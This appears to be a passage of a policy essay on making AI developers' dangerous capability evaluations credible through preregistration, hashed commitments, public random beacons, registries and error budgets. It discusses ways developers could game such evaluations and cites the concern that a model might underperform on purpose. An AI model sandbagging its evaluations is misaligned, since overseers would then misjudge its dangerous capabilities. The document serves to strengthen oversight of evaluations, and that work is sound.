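In the earlier example, dropping five tasks that gave the answer away lowered the score from 52% to 49.5%. Suppose four of the tasks that the model failed were also flawed, because the server it was supposed to attack never started. Removing all nine leaves 47 out of 91, or 51.6%, which is over the threshold again. The sentence in the plan covers both calculations. An exact version might read:

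> Two engineers who have not seen any results will check all 100 tasks for three faults: the supplied files reveal the answer, the target server does not start, or the scoring program rejects the reference solution. We will remove a task if both engineers find a fault. We will report the score with and without the removed tasks, and apply the threshold to the higher of the two scores.

The engineers can no longer search only where it helps, and the developer has already decided what to do if one score is above 50% and the other is below.

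A developer could fill all nine rows with vague phrases such as "the latest model", "appropriate tools" and "standard scoring". It could then publish the hash, test however it liked, and reveal the plan without having deviated from it. One way to catch this is to ask whether two competent teams, given only the plan, would run the same test and get the same score apart from chance.

PREP-Eval, a protocol by Carro and colleagues, orders these decisions in six phases. In phase 1, goals and objectives, evaluators identify the system and its version and define what would count as success. In phase 2, evaluation design, they select the tests and specify the analysis. Phase 3, the project plan, ends with registration, when a developer would publish the plan's hash. Phase 4, data collection, starts with pilot runs, followed by the full test. Phase 5 is data analysis. Phase 6, conclusions and review,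 ends with the final report and its list of deviations.

The protocol needs tightening for dangerous capability evaluations. At the start of phase 5, evaluators explore the data and adjust the analysis plan if they find unexpected patterns. This is normal in research, but by then the score is known, and an adjustment can move it across the threshold. The developer should therefore always report the originally planned analysis alongside the adjusted one. Carro and colleagues also don't cover how to use results to decide on deployment, so the developer has to add to the plan what action it will take based on the results. They warn that the protocol is poorly suited to very short timelines, which is a problem for outside evaluators who get a model a few days before release.

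### When the best settings are not yet known

The strongest reason not to commit early is that good elicitation takes trial and error. Suppose the developer commits to a single prompt, and the model refuses 20 of the 100 tasks because of how the prompt describes them. An afternoon spent improving the wording would have let the model solve ten of those 20, raising its score from 42% to 52%. Instead, the developer follows its plan exactly and releases the model without the stronger protections. A developer that wanted a low score could use its commitment as an excuse not to improve the prompt.

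*Best Practice*, July 2026 guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, supports this objection. The Network, a group of nine countries and the European Union, describes elicitation as "fundamentally an experimental process" and warns that evaluators who do it badly may seriously misjudge what a model can do. To find the most a model can do, an evaluator may have to adjust the prompts over several runs, for example to reduce refusals. The guidance mainly covers automatically scored tests that are simpler than tests of cyberattacks by AI agents, which involve more tools and settings to get wrong. Yet the Network also counts preregistration as best practice, so it evidently thinks preregistration is compatible with experimental elicitation.

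A developer can commit to a plan in advance and still search for good settings if the plan fixes how the search will be done and leaves the settings themselves open. The plan might give three engineers four weeks and a stated computing budget, and require them to try fine-tuning and at least six kinds of prompt, then use the setup that scores highest. The time and budget must be minimums, so that the developer can't stop at the first low score.

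The engineers should search for the best settings on tasks that won't count towards the final score. The Network says that failing to keep these tasks separate is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using two to five tasks to get to know the model, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning, and 20–30% for the final test, which nobody should look at during tuning. On a dangerous capability evaluation, tuning on the final tasks would tend to raise the score, which is the safer direction for an error. But it would also let the developer dismiss a high score as overfitting, meaning that the settings suit only those tasks.

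Keeping the tasks separate leaves fewer for the final test. If the developer saves 25 of its 100 tasks for that test, the standard error doubles to 10 points, and a model with a true rate of 52% will score below 50% about 42% of the time. To have 100 final tasks at that ratio, the developer would need 400 in all. The Network offers its percentages only as a rule of thumb, and a developer with plenty of tasks can tune on a smaller share.

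With the tasks divided, the developer can commit in two stages:

1. Before tuning, it publishes a hash of the tasks and how it has divided them, the search procedure, the scoring, the analysis, the threshold and the action.
2. After tuning, and before anyone runs the final tasks, it publishes a hash of the chosen settings and of a log of everything the engineers tried.

The threshold belongs in the first commitment because the tuning score is a good forecast of the final score. A developer that sets the threshold at 60% after seeing 54% on the tuning tasks knows the model will probably score below it.

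Vaccaro describes a similar arrangement for experiments, in which researchers write down in advance how a pilot's results will change the main study. For example, they will give the model 500 more tokens of context (a token is a short piece of text) if it gets less than 20% right, and switch to harder questions from a reserve set if it gets more than 90% right. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) also recommends registering in several stages when researchers have to develop their prompts by trial and error.

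The log should record each change the engineers made, including settings they later discarded, along with the reason and how the score changed. Readers can then see whether the engineers tried two prompts or forty. Readers still have to trust that the log is complete and that the developer didn't do most of its tuning before the first commitment.

Rules written in advance won't cover every problem. If a tool stops working halfway through testing, the developer can publish a dated amendment with its own hash, giving the reason for the change and stating which scores its staff had already seen. An amendment made before anyone runs the final tasks should do little harm to the developer's credibility. If it is made after that, readers need the result under both the old rule and the new one.

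Developers already keep records like this for finished reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 begins with a dated list of changes. On 10 February, Anthropic corrected a test score from 70.7% to 70.6%. The same day it changed its description of an earlier commitment from "all future models" above a certain level of capability to "all future frontier models", explaining that this matched the original wording. The list lets readers check that explanation for a change few of them would otherwise have noticed.

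### An exact plan that misses the danger

A developer can write an exact plan and follow it honestly, yet learn very little about whether its model is dangerous. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) set out what must be true before a low score is good evidence of safety. The evaluators must have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm. A model that fails the test tasks must be unable to do the real damage by another route. The evaluators must also have brought out the model's full abilities.

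The 100 cyberattack tasks could be inadequate in any of these ways. If every task involves breaking into a server through a software flaw, a model that fails them all might still write emails that trick employees into giving up their passwords. The plan might also allow ten minutes per task when a real attacker would let the model run for a week. In either case, the developer could still announce a score of 12%, reveal its plan and report no deviations.

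Barnett and Thiergart think developers with enough expert help may be able to justify such assumptions when the concern is misuse by people. They see no clear way to do so at present for a model acting on its own, because it might find methods no human would think of, or underperform on purpose. They want regulators to require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, and to have outside experts review them.

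The evaluation plan is a good place for that list. A developer that has committed to the claim that its tasks cover all serious cyberattacks can't say after an accident that it meant to test only one kind. But the hash doesn't improve the list, because outsiders can't criticise a plan they can't read. Carro and colleagues want outsiders to comment on a registered plan while evaluators can still change it. If the developer publishes only a hash, outsiders can't see the plan's weaknesses until the developer publishes the plan itself, after testing.

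Committing to Anthropic's staff survey in advance would not have fixed its coarse answer options. The lowest answer to the key question was a chance of less than 50%, so someone who put the chance at 40% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at zero. Even if 16 people had ticked that box and Anthropic had contacted nobody afterwards, the answers would still have been consistent with a substantial risk. METR recommends adding an option such as "less than 1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

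## Proving that the plan came before the results

Suppose a developer tests its model privately on Monday. On Tuesday it writes an evaluation plan using the methods that gave the most convenient score, and publishes the plan's hash with a timestamp. On Wednesday it runs the planned test and reports the result. The hash matches, the timestamp is genuine, and the reported run came after the commitment, but the developer chose its methods knowing roughly what score they would give.

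A timestamp shows that the plan existed by a certain date. To prove that the plan came first, the developer also needs to show that its tests began after that date. A witness who receives the plan can confirm that it exists, but can't confirm that the developer hadn't already run a test on its own computers.

Medical researchers can more easily prove that their plan came before their results, because they can't have results from patients who haven't enrolled yet. An AI developer can test its model at any time during training, so it may already have results when it commits to a plan.

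### Dates that rest on the researchers' word

Small AI projects that hash their plans often have only their own records to show the order of events. *LuthorSQL* (2026), a paper on a model that turns questions into database queries, lists when the researchers registered each plan and when they saved the first result. The gap was seven minutes for one experiment and three minutes for one round of tuning. In another case, the researchers added the plan and its results to the project's files at the same time. All these times come from a private repository, and the researchers say they will use an external registry in future. *Layered Mutability* (2026), a paper on AI agents that modify themselves, likewise concedes that no neutral party can vouch for the date of its plan.

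An external timestamp can also come too late. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, used OpenTimestamps, a free service that records hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain. For three steps of the study, the hash was recorded in a block 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so the only evidence that the plan came first for those steps is Gracia's own logs. Gracia could have avoided this by waiting for the block before starting each run.

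Even a hash registered on time doesn't show what the researchers had already seen. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026), a study of anomaly-detection software, registered hashes at four milestones with the Open Science Framework (OSF), a public registry. The researchers say they fixed the plan before inspecting any combined results for the detectors they had added. OSF can confirm that it received the first hash at 18:54 UTC on 13 October 2026, but only the researchers know what they had inspected by then.

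A plan can also be written after a test starts but before anyone sees the results. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* says that one of its plans was drafted during the run, before anyone had read an answer. If that's true, it does little harm. By contrast, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a study of how AI systems cope with long tasks, had plans for two experiments committed in advance, but we know only from the researchers' own disclosure that they looked at the results of the finished experiment three times while still collecting data for the other.

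### Luck and weak elicitation

How much a developer gains from testing before it commits depends on why the private score was low.

The model from the earlier example would solve 52% of such cyberattack tasks in the long run, and the threshold is 50%. In a private run on 100 tasks, it happens to score 46%. The developer likes this result, commits to the same methods and runs them on 100 new tasks. The chance of scoring below 50% is now about 34%, the same as if the private run had never happened.

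The new tasks are essential because a luckily low score comes partly from the model's random behaviour during the run and partly from drawing 100 tasks that happen to be hard for it. If the split is similar to that in the software repair tests described earlier, random behaviour contributes a typical error of about 3 points and the choice of tasks about 4. (The combined error is about 5 points, because the squares of independent errors add.) After a private score of 46%, a rerun on the same tasks would average about 48% and fall below the threshold about 68% of the time, so the developer would double its chances by committing to tasks it had already tried.

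Now suppose the private score was low because of weak elicitation. The developer finds that the model solves 52% of tasks when it has an hour for each, but only 40% when it has ten minutes, and commits to a plan with the ten-minute limit. On each new set of 100 tasks, the model will score below 50% about 98% of the time. Using new tasks doesn't fix this, because the time limit lowers the score on those as well.

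When a developer tries many setups and keeps the lowest score, that score is usually low partly because of luck and partly because the setup is weaker. The committed run will probably score higher than the private one, since the luck disappears, but the weaker setup will still lower the score. A threshold chosen to suit a private score also still favors the developer on new tasks.

### Preregistering for the next model

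Researchers can rule out earlier runs by planning a test for a model that isn't available yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Maria Thomas, Kristina Gligorić and Nihar Shah, June 2026) proposes this for researchers who use language models to label data. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. Under the proposed protocol, researchers develop their method on current models, then register it along with a rule for which future models are eligible. They run the final analysis on the first eligible model released after registration.

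To test how well this works, Thomas and colleagues used two tasks where they knew the right answer and could recognise a false finding.

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 100 reviews of scientific papers from 2020 | 100 pairs of diary entries from consecutive days |
| Question for the model | Did a human or an AI write this? | Which day had fewer calories? |
| True value | 0% by AI, as the reviews predate widely available chatbots | The second day in about 50% of pairs |
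| What counted as a false finding | At least 3% labelled "AI" | At least 53% labelled "Day 2" |
| False findings | 23 | 44 |
| False findings that the next model didn't repeat | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |

They tried 11 configurations on each task. Some changed the prompt, such as by describing the second day as a follow-up when people might have switched to healthier food. Others changed the temperature or gave the model ten items at a time. They planned to test 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, 14 released before their preregistration and six after, but a few did not give enough valid answers to use. Whenever a configuration produced a false finding on one model, they checked whether it also did so on the next model released.

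A dishonest researcher wouldn't pick a configuration at random, so Thomas and colleagues also simulated researchers who register either the configuration with the most extreme result on the latest model or the one that has produced the most false findings so far. At least 60% of the false findings still failed to carry over. When they analyzed each company's models separately, the figure was always at least 50%, though some of these groups were very small.

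They then followed their own protocol. Seven combinations of task and configuration had produced false findings on GPT-5.4, the last model before the preregistration. On xAI's Grok 4.20, the first eligible model afterwards, only one of the seven did, the food diary task at high temperature.

To check whether the protocol would hide real effects, Thomas and colleagues resampled the food diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. The next model detected the effect about as often as a second run of the original model did. A researcher who registered on a random day during the study period would also have had a short wait for the next model, with a median of 10.3 days.

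### How much of this was luck

The food diary result looks less impressive beside the other published scores. About 24% of all valid combinations of model and configuration produced a false finding. A configuration that produced a false finding on one model did so again on the next model 27% of the time, which is barely above the overall rate.

Chance alone would produce results like these. A model that answered by coin toss would label at least 53 of 100 pairs "Day 2" about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues chose this low threshold so they could detect small shifts, and they note that conventional statistical significance would require 59%. Only two of the 44 false findings reached 59%.

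On the peer reviews, about 12% of all valid combinations produced a false finding, but 26% of false findings carried over to the next model. Some configurations may therefore have had a lasting effect, though the numbers are small. The clearest case is giving the model ten reviews at a time. The three configurations that did this produced false findings in eight of nine cases on three consecutive Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6), but all three scored 0% on the next one, Opus 4.7.

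The protocol therefore works well against lucky results and less well against a setup that biases similar models in the same way. Weak elicitation on a dangerous capability evaluation is probably closer to the second case, because taking away a model's debugging tools, or giving it ten minutes for a task that needs an hour, would hold back almost any model. The configurations in the study instead nudged models on simple labelling questions, where the nudge could easily fail on a different model.

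Waiting for a new model would do little to prevent false findings if researchers didn't also commit to a plan. Four of the six models released after the preregistration still produced a false finding under at least one configuration, so a researcher who was free to search through configurations would have found one.

### Why a developer can't simply do the same

An outside researcher usually can't test a model before its public release, so the release date is the earliest the tests could have begun. Readers can compare that date with the date of the plan without trusting the researcher.

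Even then, outsiders may have had access to a model before its listed release date. Thomas and colleagues registered their plan on 25 March 2026 and wrote that the later models did not exist at the time. OpenRouter's page *xAI: Grok 4.20* (2026) gives 31 March as the model's release date on OpenRouter, which the researchers used to run their tests. But xAI had announced on 18 March that Grok 4.20 was leaving beta, according to Infobae's *Grok 4.20 sale de la beta y ofrece respuestas más precisas* (2026), and a copy of OpenRouter's page for the beta version gives a release date of 12 March. Some version of the model was therefore probably available to outsiders when the researchers registered. Nothing suggests that they tried it, and the beta may have differed from the final version. A stricter rule would exclude any model that has already had a public preview.

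Committing to a plan before a model's release doesn't prove that the developer wrote it before seeing results, because the developer's staff use the model for weeks or months before the public can. Selected outsiders sometimes do too. *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*, in the Free Press Journal, reported that xAI had Grok 4.5 in private testing at SpaceX and Tesla. To prove that the plan came first, the developer needs to commit to it before the model exists even inside the company.

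### Committing before training ends

During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and releases one of the last. If the developer commits to its plan before that checkpoint exists, it can't have tested that exact model first.

Carro and colleagues suggest something similar in PREP-Eval, where evaluators can specify in advance which tests will track progress during development and which they will save for the finished model. The blog post *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* describes a protocol in which researchers make one commitment before training and another after training, but before they open the data for the final test.

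The weakness is that the developer can test earlier checkpoints, and a checkpoint from last week behaves much like the final one. If the model solves 40% of tasks in ten minutes now, it will probably solve about that many when training ends. Anthropic's peer-review results show that a bias can persist across separately released models, and neighbouring checkpoints are likely to be much more alike. To avoid this problem, the developer would have to commit much earlier, perhaps before training starts, when it knows less about which tasks and tools will be suitable. The two-stage commitment described earlier would make an early plan more workable, because it fixes a search for good settings instead of the settings themselves.

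Outsiders also need to know when the final checkpoint was created, and normally only the developer can tell them. A commitment made six months before release is more convincing than one made the day before, but this is a judgement about plausibility.

Intending not to look at results early may not be enough either. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) studies how groups of small models learn to combine concepts. The researchers deposited their plan with an outside archive before training and planned not to look at any results until all 60 training runs had finished. But their software evaluated each final checkpoint as soon as it was ready, and people saw outcomes before the final verdict. The researchers report that they didn't change the plan in response to those outcomes, but admit that they didn't maintain the protection they had intended. Large developers also run automatic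 tests during training, so they would have to exclude the committed tests from those.

### Drawing tasks with a public random number

A developer can show that it ran a test after committing to the plan by building into the test a number that nobody knew at the time of the commitment. In the same way, a photograph of someone holding today's newspaper can't be older than the newspaper.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a randomness beacon, a public service that issues a new random number every minute. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* sets out a general procedure for using one, which a developer could apply like this:

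1. The developer commits to a plan that includes 1,000 tasks and a rule for selecting 100 of them. The plan also names a future time, say noon on Friday.
2. At noon on Friday, the developer takes the beacon's number, joins it to the published commitment and hashes the two. The result is the seed for the selection.
3. The seed and the rule together determine the 100 tasks. The developer runs them, and once it has opened the plan, anyone can repeat the selection.

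The developer can no longer pick 100 tasks that the model fails. NIST warns that the procedure needs a rule for selections that go wrong. If a task's server won't start, for instance, the plan should already specify which task replaces it. Otherwise, the developer could use the fault as an excuse to draw again. People who distrust the beacon's operator can add their own secret value to the commitment and reveal it afterwards, so that even the operator can't predict the seed.

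Colorado uses the same order of events to audit elections. Under the Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2023), most counties must hash their electronic record of each ballot and upload it by the tenth day after the election. On the thirteenth day, members of the public take turns rolling a ten-sided die to produce a number of at least 20 digits. Software uses this number to select ballots, and people from different parties compare the paper ballots with the electronic records. A county can't adjust its records to suit the sample because it has already submitted them. The state was still using this method in 2025, when it announced a public meeting to generate the number for the 4 November election.

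Unlike a county, an AI developer can run all 1,000 tasks before it commits, because it wrote them. When the beacon selects 100, the developer can look up the old results and present them as new, so the random number shows when the tasks were selected but not necessarily when they were run.

To show that the run took place after noon on Friday, the developer has to put the number into the tasks. It could use the number as a seed to generate the passwords on each target server, the network addresses and the secret file that the model has to steal. A transcript from an earlier run would contain the wrong values. The developer could still edit an old transcript, but this would be fabrication, not just selective reporting, and an employee might be much less willing to go along with it.

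*Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (Panossian, 2026) tested how the format of a psychological theory affects the programs that models write from it. Panossian obtained timestamps for the plan on 4 August 2026, before the NIST beacon issued the number he had chosen to use. Sixteen bits of that number decided which of two formats each part of the experiment would get. He then made 320 requests to two OpenAI models.

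Because there were only two formats, someone could have cheated by making 640 requests in advance, using both formats in every case, and keeping the half that matched the bits. It's very unlikely that Panossian did this, especially since the experiment failed, meeting only 19 of its 108 criteria when his rule required all of them.

He also reports that an earlier version of the experiment broke down, and that he corrected faults in the measurements before committing to the new plan. This is legitimate, but the beacon can't show what a researcher learned from previous attempts. A developer could privately compare results with an hour and with ten minutes per task, commit to ten minutes, wait for the beacon and then carry out a properly dated run.

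### Leaving the tasks with an outsider

If an outside evaluator writes the tasks and keeps them secret, the developer can't have run them already. The evaluator publishes a hash of the tasks and its plan, then gets access to the model. If the model isn't public yet, the evaluator can't have tested it before the date of access. The evaluator and the developer would both have to lie to fake the order of the plan and the results.

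The model usually runs on the developer's computers, so the developer may see the tasks once the test begins. The evaluator therefore needs new tasks for the next model, or at least for any repeat of the test. Replacing hard cyberattack tasks is expensive because they can take specialists days to build.

Keeping the tasks secret doesn't prevent the developer from practising on similar ones. If the developer has learned that ten minutes is too short for most cyberattacks, and it sets the time limit for the evaluator's runs, it can choose a limit that keeps scores low without seeing the tasks. The evaluator should therefore choose the elicitation, including the time limit, as well as the tasks. This takes more access and time than outside evaluators often get.

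### What logs can show

The remaining option is to keep a record of every test. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), a study of AI agents that inherit outdated notes, used software to enforce the order of its steps. The program would not start until the researchers had committed a record containing the plan's hash, and it locked each later run until they had committed the analysis of the previous one. The replication began 40 seconds after they committed the main analysis. They deposited the full set of files with OSF only after these runs, and they explicitly decline to call that deposit a preregistration.

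Detailed logs are hard to fake. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* points out that its logs record which version of the test produced them. To make a plan written after the results look as if it came first, someone would have to fabricate the output of runs that took hours and used millions of tokens.

But these logs include only the runs that a researcher chose to record. Locking one program doesn't stop anyone from testing the model with another. Even if the log is append-only, the developer could choose not to enter a run.

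To rule out earlier tests, someone independent would need to see every use of the model, including uses in the company's training systems and in employees' own experiments. Even a complete log might be hard to interpret, because an engineer who spends an afternoon asking the model to break into practice servers may be running an informal version of the evaluation or doing her ordinary work. An auditor with access to the computing records could probably spot a full run of 100 long tasks, because it would use a lot of computing, but might easily miss a trial of ten.

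### Feedback and the cost of secrecy

Carro and colleagues have a different answer to what they call covert "post-registration", registering a study that is already finished. If the plan is public, other people can comment on it, which may lead to changes. A researcher who already has the results then has to ignore good advice or redo the study. They add that an oversight body or auditor can have the same effect just by requiring minor changes.

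Some journals and review groups already use registered reports, in which reviewers assess a study's plan before the research begins and can accept the paper in advance (PCI Registered Reports, *Guide for Reviewers*).

Reviewers' requests for changes are a weaker deterrent when the work is easy to repeat. A psychologist who has tested 300 volunteers can't easily start again because a reviewer wants another question in the survey. A developer can often change a prompt, rerun 100 tasks overnight, and see whether the revised plan still gives a convenient score. The lost time and computing might not be enough to deter it.

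Feedback may do more good by improving the plan. A reviewer who knows about cyberattacks would object to a ten-minute limit, whether or not the developer had tested it privately. This matters because fresh tasks, future checkpoints and random numbers don't stop a developer from gaining an advantage through weak elicitation.

A developer that publishes only a hash gives this up, but it can recover part of the benefit by showing the plan to reviewers in confidence before committing. Carro and colleagues allow evaluators to keep a preregistration private and to share it with trusted third parties or a review board. The developer could then hash the revised plan together with the reviewers' comments and its replies, and release them all when it opens the commitment. Readers would see whether anyone had objected to the ten minutes and how the developer had replied.

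## Showing that no evaluation was dropped

A developer can prove that a plan is unchanged and predates its results, yet still mislead readers by hiding other plans. It can publish many commitments and open only the convenient ones, or run an evaluation without committing to a plan. Readers can't detect either practice from a matching hash, because they can check only the plans the developer shows them.

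### Twelve evaluations, two bad results

Suppose the developer from the first example runs all twelve of its evaluations. Ten scores fall below their thresholds, but the cyberattack score and one biology score are above theirs. The developer would like to publish only the ten lower scores. Whether anyone would notice the missing two depends on how it made its commitments.

A developer that planned twelve evaluations could commit to each one separately and timestamp the hashes in a busy public log without attaching its name. If it later opened only ten of the commitments, those ten hashes would match and their timestamps would be genuine. The other two hashes would still be in the log, but nobody could connect them to the developer or tell them apart from millions of other entries.

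Scattered hashes also let the developer cheat on a single evaluation. It can commit to twelve versions of the plan, each with a different threshold, and later reveal whichever version suits the score. This is the election prediction trick, but it needs no flaw in the hash function because each version has its own hash.

If a registry lists the commitments under the developer's name, readers who see twelve commitments and ten openings know that two evaluations are missing, but not what they were about. They may be missing for an innocent reason, such as a broken server. Suppose that 10% of evaluations fail for innocent reasons, that 10% of the rest cross their thresholds, and that the developer hides every crossing. Then 19% of its evaluations will stay closed, and a little under half of those will have crossed their thresholds. The chance that at least one of the two missing evaluations did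 so is about 72%, which justifies some hard questions but doesn't prove that the developer hid a result.

In the third arrangement, the developer puts all twelve evaluations in one document and publishes one hash. If it opens the document, readers see the names and thresholds of the two evaluations that have no results. If it opens nothing, it can't get credit for the ten good results either. (With a Merkle tree it could open some entries and not others, but the plan would still state that there were twelve.)

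A dishonest developer could get around this by committing to several lists. It doesn't know in advance which evaluations will go badly, but 79 lists would cover every way of leaving out at most two of the twelve, and a laptop could hash them all in a fraction of a second. After testing, the developer would reveal only the list that leaves out the evaluations that went badly. A single hash of the whole list is therefore convincing only if readers can also use the registry to confirm that the developer made no others.

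### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of hidden tests in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which companies want high scores. Users ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a rating for each model, much like a chess player's.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million of these contests and 243 models. They sampled contests between January and March 2025 and found unreleased variants on the main leaderboard, 10 from Google and 27 from Meta, which released Llama 4 shortly afterwards. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images. The companies could see how each variant scored and choose which one to release, while the public saw ratings only for released models.

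Singh and colleagues tested how much a company could gain by entering more than one copy or version of a model and publishing only the best score. They entered two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It replied that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could use them. Cohere, where many of the critics worked, had itself tested nine unreleased models in 2025. LMArena estimated the gain from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that this gain shrinks to zero as people cast new votes.

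The size of the effect is still unclear. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objects that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. LMArena is also right that chance could explain the difference between the two identical copies, since each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. But a company that picks the best of several scores benefits from such chance differences.

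LMArena's best argument is that new votes correct a lucky early score. This works for a leaderboard that keeps testing a model after its release. But a dangerous capability evaluation usually produces one score in one report, with no new votes to correct it.

Neither side disputes that companies tested unreleased models and that the public never saw many of the results. Singh and colleagues want the operator to publish every score permanently and limit how many variants a company can test at once, perhaps to three. Under LMArena's September 2025 policy, companies still receive results for unreleased models privately and can withdraw a model during testing. LMArena labels a rating preliminary until enough people have voted after the model's release. It doesn't promise to disclose how many variants the company tested, although it has the number and could publish it without identifying the variants.

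### Tests that disappear between reports

Readers can also check for dropped tests by comparing a company's reports, if the reports are similar enough. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that only six of nine AI providers published safety comparisons between versions of their models.

One test that disappeared is MRCR, which measures how well a model finds particular passages in a very long text. According to the technology site All Things How, which cites the system card, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.2% on texts of about 256,000 tokens, down from 91.9% for Opus 4.6, and 32.2% on texts of about a million tokens, down from 78.3%. Anthropic had already left MRCR out of its system card for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April 2026. An Anthropic employee said the company was phasing the test out because it relied on distracting passages in a way that real work doesn't, and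 that a test called GraphWalks was more useful. He wrote that Anthropic had kept MRCR in the Opus 4.7 card for the sake of honesty but would leave it out in future.

These are reasonable grounds for dropping a test, and a company trying to hide a weakness would be unlikely to publish the 32.2% figure. But outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic lost confidence in MRCR before or after its new models did badly on it. If Anthropic had published a dated note after Opus 4.6 saying that GraphWalks would replace MRCR, outsiders could tell which came first.

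OpenAI's replacement of one test is easier to trust because the company disclosed the test's weakness before dropping it. In its report on GPT-5, OpenAI published results from its standard test of whether models refuse forbidden requests, and warned that recent models scored almost perfectly on it. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI instead reported results from a harder set of conversations and explained that the old test had stopped being informative. OpenAI also had little to gain by dropping the old scores, since they were good.

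These cases show that companies test more than they publish and change their tests between models, often for good reasons, so a missing evaluation wouldn't look unusual. They aren't evidence that a developer has hidden a bad result on a dangerous capability evaluation, because MRCR measures a useful skill and Chatbot Arena measures popularity.

### Four rules for a registry

A registry can make omissions visible if it enforces four rules:

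1. Every commitment carries the developer's name. The developer signs it with a key that readers know, and commitments by its subsidiaries and contractors appear under the same name.
2. The registry numbers the commitments and never deletes one. Each entry states which model the plan covers and how many evaluations it contains. Without the second figure, a developer could register hundreds of trivial tests, one at a time, so that two unopened entries looked like clutter.
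3. Each commitment has an opening deadline, which the developer sets when it commits and can't extend by itself. The deadline might be 30 days after the model's release or one year after the commitment, whichever is earlier. The second date covers models that the company never releases.
4. The developer gives a reason for every evaluation that it abandons or leaves unopened, and states whether anyone had seen results when it made the decision.

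The case of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the value of a deadline. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released the model without a safety report, apparently breaking its promises to governments. For some weeks, outsiders couldn't tell whether Google was late, had skipped some tests or disliked the results. By July, the table in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) listed chemical and biological test results for the model, in moderate detail. With an agreed deadline, outsiders would have known when the lack of a report became a reason for concern.

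Small research projects already come close to following the rules. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026), on AI models that predict the effects of actions, lists all five of the researchers' OSF registrations. All are public, and one includes a record that work stopped before the planned run. The researchers also logged each time they opened real outcome data. *LuthorSQL* has a similar list, but its registrations were private files, so readers have to trust that the list is complete.

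The fourth rule requires a separate reason for each evaluation because a general explanation can hide a lot. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured this for safety frameworks, the documents in which companies promise to test their models and say what they will do about the results. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and compared the changes with each company's account of them. Companies didn't properly identify 64% of the significant changes, and didn't mention 30% even in general terms. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies failed to identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

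A language model did the first round of coding, and nobody else coded the changes independently of Zhu, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but the remedy doesn't depend on them. California requires large developers to justify a significant change to their framework within 30 days, but as Zhu points out, a company can explain why it revised a document without listing what it changed. Similarly, a company could write "we updated our tests to reflect current risks" whether it had removed one evaluation or six. Anthropic has published marked-up copies of its recent framework revisions, and in the one that Zhu checked in full, the markings covered all five significant changes, including two that a reader would have missed without them.

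### Charging for every start

Under these rules a developer can still abandon an evaluation that is going badly, give a plausible reason and start again. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* describes the Discovery Certification Protocol (September 2026), which penalizes this. The protocol is for auditing claims that an AI research agent has found something new. Its designers use an error budget, the largest chance of a wrong conclusion that they will accept. In two of their audits, they divided a 5% budget among seven checks in advance. An audit uses up its budget as soon as it starts, even if it fails or nobody finishes it.

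A developer could use the same accounting for safety tests. Suppose a model would solve exactly 50% of cyberattack tasks in the long run, which is enough to require the stronger protections. To keep the risk of wrongly clearing such a model to at most 5%, the developer clears a model only if it solves 41 or fewer of 100 tasks. But if the developer can abandon bad runs and start again with new tasks, it has about a 20% chance of clearing the model at least once in five starts.

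With an error budget, the plan would divide the 5% among five possible starts, 1% each. To be cleared, the model would have to solve 37 tasks or fewer on any one start, and the chance of wrongly clearing it over all five would be about 3%. A run that the developer abandons after 60 tasks still uses up its 1%. After five starts, the developer has no error budget left and has to treat the model as over the threshold.

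The lower limit also makes honest developers' models more likely to fail. A model with a true rate of 35% would pass a single test about 91% of the time at the 41-task limit, but only about 70% at the 37-task limit. The developer could reduce this drop by giving the first start most of the budget, since it will usually need only one start.

The protocol also requires every attempt to stay in the record, including those that ran out of time or crashed. In one audit, a protected file changed during a check, leaving 59 usable comparisons out of 60. The researchers reported that part of the audit as inconclusive and gave the reason as "audit incomplete". A registry of safety tests could use the same label so that a broken evaluation isn't recorded as a pass or left blank.

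All of this depends on correctly counting the audits that were started. The protocol calls for an independent authority to record each audit before it begins and check the count against records from the company that provides the model. The researchers ran their own audits without such an authority, so they have tested the arithmetic but not this protection. The check would also be weaker when a developer tests its own model, because the company under suspicion would be supplying the records.

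### Evaluations that nobody registered

If a developer registers ten evaluations and runs two more in private, even a complete registry will show only ten commitments and ten openings. An obvious response is to refuse credit for unregistered evaluations. If a company announces that its model failed an unregistered biology test, readers should treat the claim as advertising.

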